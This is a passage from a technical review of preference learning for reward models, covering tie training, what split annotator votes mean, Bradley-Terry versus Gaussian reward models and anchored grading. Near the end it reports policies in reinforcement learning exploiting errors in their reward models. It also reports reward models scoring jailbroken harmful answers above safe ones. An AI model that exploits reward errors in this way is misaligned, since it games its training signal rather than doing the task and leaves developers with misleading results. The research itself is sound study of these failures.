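Liu, Xiong and colleagues had already used similar pairs to train reward models with RRM, a method they introduced in 2025 that adds neutral pairs without targeting particular spurious features. According to Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, RRM gives these pairs soft labels instead of random winners. If the soft label is one half, the average gradient is the same as in tie training. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues also suggest making tie-like pairs by combining material from different prompts. For example, two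 answers that both ignore the question are about equally useless, but they may differ in length, tone and many other ways.

Such methods can add a lot of data, and therefore a lot of computation. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, ask whether fewer ties would do. They make a tie by taking the winner of an ordinary pair and changing only its spurious features. After training a model on the ordinary pairs, they measure the margin it gives to each tie. A tie with a margin of zero has no effect, because the model is already indifferent. They prove that, if the spurious differences follow a particular Gaussian distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

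m · tanh(m/2)

A tie helps more the larger the size of its margin, so a tie with a margin of 2 should help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. The proof covers small additions of ties. Developers can compute the margin of every tie and keep the ties with the largest margins, which requires no further training.

The rule worked better than random selection in their tests. On a hotel task with reversed correlations, training on 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1 percent accuracy, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 random ties. They also took pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, and inserted emojis so that the safe response usually had more of them. On test data with this pattern reversed, 500 chosen ties gave 68.4 percent accuracy and 500 random ones gave 59.3 percent. A method that needs more computation, which estimates each tie's effect from the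 curvature of the loss, did about as well as the rule on the hotel task and worse on the emoji task.

Selecting the tied pairs with the largest margins would be risky if people had reported the ties. In these experiments, the responses were equal by construction, so a large margin meant that the model was wrong. But when an annotator has carelessly clicked "tie" on a pair with an obvious winner, the margin may be large because the model is right. The rule would select those mistakes, and training on them would teach the model to give less reward for quality. Developers would need to recheck the selected pairs before using them.

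Developers can also choose the labels on tied pairs to counteract a bias, instead of assigning them at random. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses pairs that are equally factual but differ in style, and always labels as the winner the response in the style that the ordinary pairs disfavour. It weights these pairs so that the average style difference across the whole dataset is zero. This removes a bias in the ordinary data that random labels only dilute. But developers need to know which style to correct for, and random labels are safer if they get that wrong. *Style-Debiased DPO* does not test the two kinds of label against each other.

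### Why ties hurt in one study and helped in another

Chen and colleagues found that adding tied pairs to the training data for plain DPO made models worse, while Moya, Semendinger and colleagues found that it made a model better. Both groups used the same loss and recorded every tie as a win for one of the responses.

The labels differed because Chen and colleagues always labelled the translation with the slightly higher BLEURT score the winner. If BLEURT overrates some feature, those labels would consistently favour translations with that feature, whereas random labels would not. But the scores were so close that many of the labels were probably little better than random, and the average margin on tied pairs stayed near zero during training. The difference in labels alone is therefore unlikely to explain the conflict.

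The content of the ties probably matters more. The options in the informative hotel ties differed as much as possible in irrelevant details and hardly at all in quality, so training on them shrank the weights on those details. The tied translations could differ in accuracy, fluency and style at once, with strengths in one offsetting weaknesses in another. Balanced labels on such a pair reduce the model's overall margin, which can weaken useful distinctions as well as useless ones.

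The tests also differed. The hotel test counted how often the model picked the better option. This depends only on the sign of the margin, so halving every margin would not change the score. Chen and colleagues judged the text their models wrote. That text depends on how far training has moved the policy, and therefore on the size of the margins. They also tested on the same kinds of text as they trained on, where a feature that merely accompanies quality is still a useful guide. Tie training is meant to help when the feature no longer accompanies quality.

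The two findings are therefore compatible, because ties can make a policy worse at the task it trained on but more reliable when circumstances change. To measure each effect, researchers could train one model with random labels on ties and another with a tie-aware loss, then judge the text each writes before and after the correlations shift.

### When the judge is wrong about what is equal

All of these results come from models with one to seven billion parameters or from smaller networks, and mostly from ties that the researchers constructed. In the hotel experiments, the researchers wrote the formula for quality, so they knew which hotels were equally good. With essays or medical answers, someone has to judge whether two are equally good.

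Random labels protect against mistakes about which response is better, because nobody has to decide, but not against mistakes about whether the two are equal. Suppose judges are impressed by polish and call two responses equal when the more polished one is half a unit worse in quality for each extra unit of polish. The random labels then push the model towards giving both responses the same reward, and so towards rewarding a unit of polish as much as half a unit of quality. In the earlier example, the reward for polish would fall from 0.55 to only 0.39, instead of 0.21.

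Small, unsystematic errors do much less harm. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues tested near-ties in a simple linear model. The differences in quality were small compared with the spurious differences and equally likely to go either way. The model's weights on spurious features still fell sharply.

Developers should therefore have ties judged more carefully than ordinary comparisons. An expert who spends an hour checking two medical answers can establish that they are equally accurate even though one sounds more authoritative. Training on that pair would reduce the reward for sounding authoritative, which a hurried annotator might have mistaken for accuracy. The model would still reward any feature that misleads the expert too.

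Developers would also need the judges to say that two responses are equal. An even vote is not enough, because judges who strongly disagree can also split evenly.

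## Does a split vote mean indifference, noise or lasting disagreement?

Training should treat indifference, noise and lasting disagreement differently, but an even split in forced-choice votes could come from any of the three. Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly what such votes cannot show and which extra questions would show it.

### Three numbers behind one vote

Their model gives each judge stable habits. Shown responses A and B, a judge prefers A with some probability, prefers B with some probability, and otherwise has no strict preference. Call the first probability minus the second the judge's lean. It runs from −1 for someone who always prefers B to 1 for someone who always prefers A. Three numbers then describe the pair:

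- **m**, the mean direction, is the average lean across judges.
- **v**, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of the lean between judges.
- **a** is the share of judges who have no strict preference at the moment of judging.

In a forced choice, the model has judges without a preference toss a fair coin. They add equally to both sides, so A's share of the vote is (1 + m)/2 whatever v and a may be. Unlimited votes therefore identify m and nothing else. The other two numbers can take any non-negative values that satisfy

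a ≤ 1 − |m| and v ≤ 1 − a − m²

A 50–50 vote gives m = 0, but three extreme cases could produce it. Every judge could pick at random each time (v = 0, a = 0), half could always pick A and half always B (v = 1, a = 0), or every judge could be indifferent (v = 0, a = 1). Uneven votes are ambiguous too. At 70–30, m is 0.4, but v can be anything from 0 to 0.84.

The second inequality also shows that m², v and a add up to at most 1. The difference between their sum and 1 is noise, meaning variation in what the same judge would answer on different occasions.

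### Asking twice and allowing "no preference"

To find v, developers can put the same question to the same person twice. Suppose a judge picks A with probability p in a forced choice. Two answers from that judge differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Two answers from different judges differ with probability 2P(1 − P), where P is the average of p. Average the first expression over judges, subtract it from the second, and what remains is twice the variance of p. The lean equals 2p − 1, so its variance is four times that of p, and

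disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = v/2

To find a, developers can add a "no preference" button and count how many judges press it.

For example, imagine 100 judges comparing the two retirement toasts. Thirty always prefer the plain one, 30 always prefer the shipping forecast, 20 have no preference, and 20 go by their mood that day. When forced to choose, they split evenly, and two different judges disagree half the time. When they answer again, only the last 40 judges ever change their answers, and they do so half the time, so 20 percent of all answers change. The 30-point gap between the two rates gives v = 0.6. The 20 judges with no preference press the button, so a = 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 is noise.

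| Cause of the 50–50 vote | Two judges disagree | One judge disagrees with self | Judges press "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Lasting split | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Universal indifference | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| The toasts | 50% | 20% | 20% |

Developers need to repeat comparisons with the same annotators and also offer a tie button. Repeats alone can't distinguish noise from indifference, and the button alone can't distinguish noise from lasting disagreement.

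All the experiments by Saravanan and colleagues use synthetic data generated from their own model, so they check the algebra but provide no evidence about people. In the test of whether the data would lead developers to treat each pair correctly, every simulated pair had 512 forced votes, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with the button. Real preference datasets have at most a handful of labels per pair, far too few to estimate v for a single pair. But the formula also holds for averages. If developers had two people label each of several thousand pairs, and had one of them answer again later, they could estimate the average v for poems or for medical questions.

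The method assumes that a judge's second answer doesn't depend on the first, beyond what the judge's habits explain. An indifferent judge who remembers choosing "Hello! How can I help?" might choose it again to seem consistent. If half of the indifferent judges did this, judges would contradict themselves 25 percent of the time instead of 50, and v would come out at 0.5 even though nobody had a preference.

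An experiment by Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, suggests that annotators are unlikely to repeat a choice from memory after several days. Fifty annotators picked the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed them the response they had rejected moments earlier as if it were their choice, and in 91 percent of those cases they did not report the swap. The result also suggests that many of the preferences were weak, although some annotators may have skimmed the text or trusted the page.

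The assumption that indifferent judges toss a coin also needs checking. Suppose everyone is indifferent but 60 percent click on the longer response. The vote is then 60–40, as if m were 0.2, so forced choices no longer identify even the mean direction. The button also solves this problem, because indifferent judges no longer have to pick a side.

### Do people agree with themselves?

Few datasets let researchers tell indifference, noise and lasting disagreement apart. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), annotator identifiers are not reliably available, so even when a person has judged the same pair twice, researchers may be unable to link the two answers.

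The most relevant evidence comes from a small study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons in which they had originally preferred one side, and they preferred the same side again 68.0 percent of the time. They did so in 73.9 percent of the 46 comparisons where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6 percent of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better", a difference that could be due to chance in samples this small.

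In the notation above, the rate at which people disagree with themselves is (1 − m² − v)/2. If every changed answer was a reversal, the 32 percent rate implies that m² + v averages 0.36, and that noise and indifference make up the other 0.64. But some participants may only have moved to "about the same", which also counted as a change. The data don't show how much of the 0.36 is a shared direction and how much is lasting disagreement, because participants judged answers to their own queries and no two saw the same pair.

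In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs within and across sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20 percent of the time and is asked the same question twice will answer differently the second time in 32 percent of cases (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), the same rate as in the memory study. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), also found less stable answers on controversial pairs, though in its first experiment average stability fell below 90 percent in only one scenario.

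Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models matched, so some people were changing how they decided as well as wavering. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Such changes make it hard to choose how long to wait before repeating a question. People may remember their answer after a few minutes, but after a few weeks a real change of mind would count as noise.

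Pairs like the greetings do seem to produce arbitrary answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the PRISM dataset for people who had scored the same response more than once on a 100-point scale. One annotator had given "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 repeats with scores at least 15 points apart, they attributed 57 percent to content that gave no basis for a preference and 32 percent to preferences that people construct on the spot when there are several reasonable ways to judge a response. These 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't show how common inconsistency is. Scores can also change when comparisons would not, because a judge in a generous mood may score both responses higher.

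### Ties against wins, and wins against wins

When judges may declare a tie, much of their disagreement is about whether the answers differ enough to pick a winner. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had six people compare 120 pairs of answers, then excluded one who agreed less with the rest. In 63 percent of the disagreements between two of the remaining five, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well.

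*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports a similar pattern for comparisons of research ideas. Two people gave the same answer 44.0 percent of the time and opposite answers 10 percent of the time. In the other 46 percent, one of them called a tie and the other picked a side. If they had been forced to choose and had chosen at random when indifferent, half of that 46 percent would have become opposite answers, raising the apparent disagreement to at least 33 percent of comparisons.

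Other disagreements are direct clashes. Zhang and colleagues read samples of pairs with opposed preferences and sorted the causes into ten categories, of which these were among the most common:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

A split vote on a pair of responses could have several causes. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses run to 356 and 53 words. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the texts and did not ask anyone twice. Their study shows that the disagreements have understandable reasons, but not that they last. Someone who prefers the long answer today may prefer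 the short one tomorrow, or may read an ambiguous prompt differently next time.

Lasting disagreement may come from different readings of the instructions rather than different views of the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each would answer consistently, so repeating the comparisons would show persistent disagreement, although clearer instructions might remove it.

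### What the reward means when judges want different things

A Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, however divided the judges are. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) examine what that score measures. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, instructions or mood.

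Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model's scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that uses each response's average share of the vote against all the others. Ideally, the scores would rank responses by their average value to the judges. The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared and that the model can give each response any score.

The main step is short. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which requires for every response A that

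Σ σ(r_A − r_C) = Σ P(A beats C)

where both sums run over the other responses C. The right-hand side is A's total vote share. Add ½ to both sides, for A against itself, and the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of r_A for every response. A higher average vote share therefore always means a higher score.

Suppose judges compare three answers to a user's question about Schrödinger's cat: one technical, one plain and one rambling. Physics students make up 60 percent of the judges and laypeople 40 percent. Each judge always picks the answer they value more.

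| Answer | Value to students | Value to laypeople | Average value | Average vote share | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 0 |
| Plain | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 0.31 |
| Rambling | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | −1.24 |

The technical answer has by far the highest average value, and 60 percent of judges prefer it to the plain one. The plain answer still gets the highest reward, because everybody prefers it to the rambling answer, while laypeople prefer the rambling answer to the technical one. If developers removed the rambling answer from the data, the technical answer's reward would be 0.41 higher than the plain one's.

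If the students understood this, they could put the technical answer back in first place by pretending to prefer the rambling answer to the plain one. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is known to be vulnerable to such misreports.

A better way of fitting the scores would not recover the averages either. If the technical answer were worth 1.1 to the students instead of 10, every vote would stay the same, but the technical answer's average value would drop to 0.66, below the plain answer's 1.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone. The Bradley-Terry order is correct under the fairly general condition that values vary around their averages independently and in the same way for every response. Unequal dispersions and groups with consistent tastes both violate that condition.

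It is debatable whether developers should want the average. In an example from the paper, most users of a college advice chatbot have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Averaging would protect those students because it takes into account how much each person stands to gain or lose. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

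### A range of rewards instead of one

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model to return a probability distribution over values for each response. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which judges chose the more helpful response in one half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other. The reward model's input did not include which instruction applied. In one version, differences between responses explained 89 percent of the variation in reward after training on the helpfulness half, 77 percent after training on the harmlessness half, and 53 percent after training on both. The lower figure for the combined data indicated that the model lacked information relevant to the judgments, even though no one had labelled what was missing.

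Developers can then score each response cautiously, near the bottom of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 percent of the prompts. Their best cautious version did so for 13.4 percent. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model. Without the caution, the same distributional model preferred the harmful answer for 32.1 percent of the prompts, more than the ordinary model did, so the improvement came from avoiding responses with a wide range of values.

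A wide range signals a possible problem but doesn't identify its cause. The model learns the range from forced choices by unidentified annotators, which can't distinguish lasting disagreement from noise on any given pair. In this case, the researchers knew the cause because the dataset had two sets of instructions. It is also unclear whether comparisons can determine a separate variance for each response.

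### Averaging, personalising and asking

Saravanan and colleagues suggest asking for more information or abstaining when many judges have no strict preference. Otherwise, they suggest personalising if v is high and averaging the votes if it is low.

Averaging cancels noise only if the errors don't lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of this bias may arise because random scores average about 50, which would lower the ratings of clearly harmful prompts. Even so, averaging in more random ratings would not remove the error.

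Personalising suits lasting differences of taste, such as how long an answer should be. When annotators have understood the instructions differently, developers should rewrite the instructions instead. Personalising is also doubtful for the immigration question, where it would mean telling each user what they already believe. Saravanan and colleagues state that v measures how lasting a disagreement is, not whether a model should cater to it.

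The advice to ask or abstain when a is high suits some cases much better than others. Asking makes sense when a prompt is ambiguous, or when a judge declines to choose because serious considerations conflict, but users don't want a chatbot to ask which greeting they would like. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight judgements on content like greetings, but a developer who is confident that the responses are equally good can do better by recording a tie. A single "no preference" button doesn't separate such ties from the cases where asking makes sense. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot compare" would let developers measure the share of each.

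A model trained to ask clarifying questions may score worse on automatic tests. Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade responses to ambiguous prompts out of 10. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, and those that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94. They also looked at the WildBench prompts most likely to divide people. WildBench is a benchmark judged by a language model. In six of the ambiguous cases, one model had asked for clarification, and that model lost five of the six.

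## Can a separate variance for each response be learned from comparisons?

A reward model that returned a dispersion s as well as a mean r could flag the shipping forecast as a contested output without anyone questioning the judges twice. Several groups have built such models, but they usually train them on forced choices, which carry far less information about s than about r.

### A network with two outputs

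The Gaussian reward model attaches a language model to Thurstone's Case III. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe a typical design. They remove the layer that predicts the next word, so that the network turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers. One weighted sum of these numbers gives r. Another, passed through a function that keeps it positive, gives s². Training adjusts both to make the recorded choices probable, with the loss that Siththaranjan and colleagues used in 2023:

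loss = −log Φ((r_chosen − r_rejected) / √(s²_chosen + s²_rejected))

Training with this loss reduces s when the model already scores the chosen response higher, because smaller dispersions make that choice more probable. When the model scores the rejected response higher, larger dispersions make the choice more probable, so training increases s. As a result, s grows where the means often disagree with the recorded choices. People may disagree about those responses, but careless clicks or a network too weak to learn why one response is better would have the same effect.

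The loss depends on the two variances only through their sum, so a comparison raises or lowers both by the same amount and can't show which response is contested.

The method works in an easy case that Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Every judge valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the judges valued an option at twice its number and half at zero. After training on comparisons, the model gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8. But any option here could be compared with any other, whereas a response to a real prompt is usually compared with only one other response.

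On real data the results were mixed. In the jailbreak test, the Gaussian version scored the harmful answer higher for 30.5 percent of the prompts, compared with 25.1 percent for an ordinary reward model. Scoring responses cautiously reduced this to 20.3 percent but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

### Every prompt can have its own unit

Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot determine two things in a Gaussian reward model, the zero point of r and the common scale of r and s. Adding a constant to every r leaves the predicted votes unchanged, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number also leaves them unchanged, because the margin and the noise change by the same factor.

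Psychologists have known for decades that different sets of Case III parameters can describe the same paired comparisons. Tsai (2000) already called this well known in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005), in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, explain that the problem arises because a judge's choice depends only on the difference between two latent utilities. Researchers need extra constraints to recover the utilities from these differences.

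One unknown constant for the whole dataset would be harmless, since developers could absorb it into β. But judges only compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Let c(x) be any positive function of the prompt x and b(x) any function at all. Replace each r by c(x)·r + b(x) and each s by c(x)·s. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

[c(x)·r_A + b(x) − c(x)·r_B − b(x)] / √(c(x)²·s_A² + c(x)²·s_B²) = (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)

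so every win rate stays the same. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this freedom by fixing the noise in advance.

Suppose the true margin is 1 on both a tax question and a request for a poem. A Gaussian model could fit all the votes perfectly with margins of 1 and 3. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy for those rewards would multiply the reference odds by about 7 on the tax question and about 400 on the poem. No single β corrects both. A real network will settle on some unit for each prompt, but that unit depends on its starting weights and architecture rather than on the votes.

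*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) draws a reward for each response from its Gaussian and applies the logistic function to the difference, which amounts to adding logistic noise of a fixed size. Larger margins and larger dispersions can still offset each other, even though the fixed noise seems to fix the unit, because logistic noise is nearly the same as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.7. A margin of 1 with no Gaussian noise gives a 73 percent vote, and a margin of 2 with a dispersion of 2.08 for each response gives 72 percent. Telling the two apart would take thousands of votes on the pair.

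Their model scored 84.2 percent on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. A Bradley-Terry model scored 82.9 percent and the average of five Bradley-Terry models 84.8. Sun and colleagues found s itself to be a poor measure of uncertainty, because its size means little without the gap between the means. They measure how far a response's distribution overlaps with those of other responses instead. For two responses with the same dispersion, the overlap is

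exp(−d² / (8s²))

which does not change if d and s are both multiplied by the same number. The overlap therefore avoids the problem of the missing unit.

To test it, they reversed a share of the training labels. The measured uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell, as it should. But a model with fixed noise would produce the same pattern, because reversed labels shrink its margins and smaller margins mean more overlap, so the test doesn't show that the second output had learned anything. Subtracting the overlap from the reward did help in reinforcement learning, where the policy improved for longer and reached a higher peak than one trained on Bradley-Terry rewards.

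### Four responses, and different means

A prompt with n responses has n means and n dispersions. Fixing the origin and the unit leaves 2n − 2 unknowns, and the comparisons provide n(n − 1)/2 win rates.

| Responses to the prompt | Win rates | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 28 | 14 |

Learning a separate variance for each response requires at least four responses, each compared with every other, as Thurstone found in 1927. Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, counted the pairs left in two open datasets after removing ties. In HelpSteer2, 6,764 of the 6,765 prompts had a single pair of responses. In HelpSteer3, 22,112 of 22,756 did. Comparing every pair among three or more responses always forms a closed loop,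 and only one HelpSteer3 prompt had comparisons that formed one.

Four responses may still be too few. If four toasts had equal merit, votes on all six pairs would split evenly whatever the toasts' dispersions, so the votes couldn't show which toast had an unusual dispersion. A toast's dispersion affects the votes only when its opponents differ from it in quality, and it can be estimated only if something else establishes how large those differences are.

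The evidence against Case V can be faint, as the shipping forecast shows. If it has been compared only with one ordinary toast two points worse and another two points better, Case V fits both results exactly by placing the toasts too close together, as in the earlier example. The error shows only when the two ordinary toasts are compared with each other. Case V predicts that the worse one will win three times in 100, but it actually wins about three times in 100,000. Even if Case V were right, the worse toast would lose all of 100 votes one time in 20.

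A network can make up for some of this by pooling data across prompts. If eccentric responses appear for thousands of prompts, sometimes compared with better responses and sometimes with worse ones, the network may learn to associate eccentricity with a large s. This depends on the unit of reward being about the same for all those prompts, an assumption that cannot be tested with the votes.

### What a tie rate adds

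Now let judges declare a tie, and suppose they do so whenever the difference they perceive is smaller than 0.5. Write w for the standard deviation of the difference, √(s_A² + s_B²). If the two means are equal, the tie rate is

2Φ(0.5/w) − 1

which is 38 percent when w is 1 and 20 percent when w is 2. Forced-choice votes would be even in both cases. With the tie button, 100 judgements would contain about 38 ties in one case and 20 in the other, a gap that chance would rarely hide.

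The threshold also sets the scale of r and s. If we multiply every r and s by 10 and leave the threshold at 0.5, the first tie rate drops from 38 percent to 4 percent, so the model no longer fits the votes.

For unequal means, the Glenn-David calculation works with one change. Let z₋ be the z-value of the share of judgements that A wins, and z₊ the z-value of the share that A wins or ties. With a threshold of t, z₋ equals (d − t)/w and z₊ equals (d + t)/w. Solving for the two unknowns gives

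w = 2t / (z₊ − z₋) and d = w(z₊ + z₋) / 2

If 40 percent choose A, 20 percent declare a tie and 40 percent choose B, then z₊ is 0.25 and z₋ is −0.25. If t is 0.5, then w is about 2 and d is zero.

One pair reveals only w, which combines the two dispersions. With three responses we can separate them, because

s_A² = (w_AB² + w_AC² − w_BC²) / 2

Suppose the forecast ties with each of two ordinary toasts 20 percent of the time, the ordinary toasts tie with each other 38 percent of the time, and the remaining votes in each pair split evenly. The two comparisons with the forecast then have w = 2, and the third has w = 1. This gives the forecast a dispersion of √3.5, or 1.87, and each ordinary toast a dispersion of 0.71. With ties, the dispersions can therefore be learned from three responses instead of four, and the means need not differ.

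All of this requires a fixed threshold. Khorasani and colleagues point out that if every prompt can have its own cut-offs between grades, those cut-offs can offset any change in the noise, so tie rates can't show whether one prompt is noisier than another. Within a prompt, we could still rank the dispersions if judges apply the same threshold to every pair. They may not, since it could be easier to choose between a shipping forecast and a plain toast than between two plain toasts. Near-copies also tie often because a judge who likes one likes the other, and the formula would wrongly assign them low dispersion.

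Zhang and colleagues trained a Gaussian reward model that treats a difference between two responses' rewards as a tie if it is within 0.5, a slight preference if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and a significant preference if it is larger. Their loss compares the predicted shares of these answers with the annotators' answers. They tested the model against the plain Gaussian model, which ignores ties and degrees of preference.

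They also tested whether each model could identify the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. A model's score is the chance that it ranks a random pair of this kind as more divisive than a random pair on which annotators agreed, so guessing scores 50 percent.

| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: finding divided pairs | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: finding divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
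| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 66.3% | 45.8% | 68.3% | 48.2% |
| Plain Gaussian | 53.3% | 54.9% | 57.4% | 57.3% |
| Gaussian with ties and grades | 66.4% | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.2% |

The plain Gaussian model predicted preferences on MultiPref barely better than chance. Adding ties and grades raised its accuracy to the Bradley-Terry level and improved its detection of divided pairs, clearly on MultiPref but hardly at all on HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues also changed the form of the loss and allowed for correlated judgements, so the ties may account for only part of the improvement. Even the better model detects divided pairs poorly. At 61.5 percent, it would put a divided pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order nearly four times in ten.

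### Asking about one response at a time

Fang and colleagues solve the problem with a different kind of label. For each response, a judge says whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one, which amounts to grading it bad, normal or good. They call the two bars anchors. If the bars stand at τ₁ and τ₂, the chance of clearing bar k is

q_k = Φ((r − τ_k) / s)

Let z₁ and z₂ be the z-values of these two probabilities. Then z₁ equals (r − τ₁)/s and z₂ equals (r − τ₂)/s, and subtracting one from the other eliminates r:

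s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

This is the same algebra as for ties, except that the two thresholds are on the quality of one response instead of the difference between two, so no second response is needed.

If the bars are at −1 and 1, an ordinary toast with a mean of 0 and a dispersion of 0.71 clears the low bar 92 percent of the time and the high bar 8 percent. The shipping forecast, with the same mean and a dispersion of 2, clears them 69 and 31 percent of the time, respectively. Those percentages correspond to z-values of 0.5 and −0.5, so s = 2/1 = 2 and r = −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0. If the bars mean the same thing on every prompt, they also give all prompts a common origin and unit.

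Fang and colleagues prove that the errors in r and s shrink at a rate set by the smaller of the two datasets, so having many comparisons cannot compensate for having few grades. In a simulation with known means and dispersions, the anchored model recovered both, but the plain Gaussian model did not. The anchored model kept its advantage even when the researchers corrupted 40 percent of the grades.

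Existing preference datasets rarely grade single responses, so the real experiments used machine-made grades. One set came from a small Skywork reward model, and two came from the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rated each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. The researchers set the bars so that a quarter of the responses fell below the low one and a quarter above the high one.

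The comparisons came from MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, in which ten reward models stand in for human judges. A tie counted as half a vote for each side, and the researchers discarded pairs that came out exactly even. Both steps throw away evidence about dispersion that the tie rates could have provided. They then trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. These are some of the accuracies on RewardBench, with a range for the three sources of grades:

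| Comparisons and model size | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | Bradley-Terry, majority votes | Plain Gaussian | Gaussian with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 75.9% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |
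| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |

The anchored models usually perform best, and by a wide margin on MultiPref. With half of the grades removed, they still beat nearly all the other models. The plain Gaussian model beats Bradley-Terry on vote shares in four of these eight rows and loses in the other four, so adding a second output trained on comparisons alone did not consistently help.

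Fang and colleagues also used the three-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref to improve a small policy, and scored the results with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates up to 64 responses and the reward model being tested picks one. The anchored models picked better responses than the three models without anchors, which performed about equally well. The anchored model with Skywork grades did best.

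In reinforcement learning, policies trained on the anchored models improved steadily, but those trained on the plain Gaussian model and on majority votes soon got worse because they learned to exploit errors in the reward. The Gaussian model's free unit may have contributed to the decline of its policy, since the votes don't prevent such a model from giving some prompts far larger margins than others.

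In best-of-N selection, the anchored models did even better when they scored each response by a low quantile of its distribution. At the 10th percentile, for example, the score is r − 1.28s. The ordinary toast would get −0.9 and the shipping forecast −2.6, so the toast would rank higher although the two have the same mean.

### Better labels or a better model?

The anchored models were trained with more information than the baselines. On RewardBench, Skywork's reward model alone scores 93.1 percent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 86.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 81.7, so a model could gain by imitating them even if it learned nothing about dispersion. Training a model on the same grades and comparisons with s held constant would help measure that gain, but Fang and colleagues' baselines do not include such a model.

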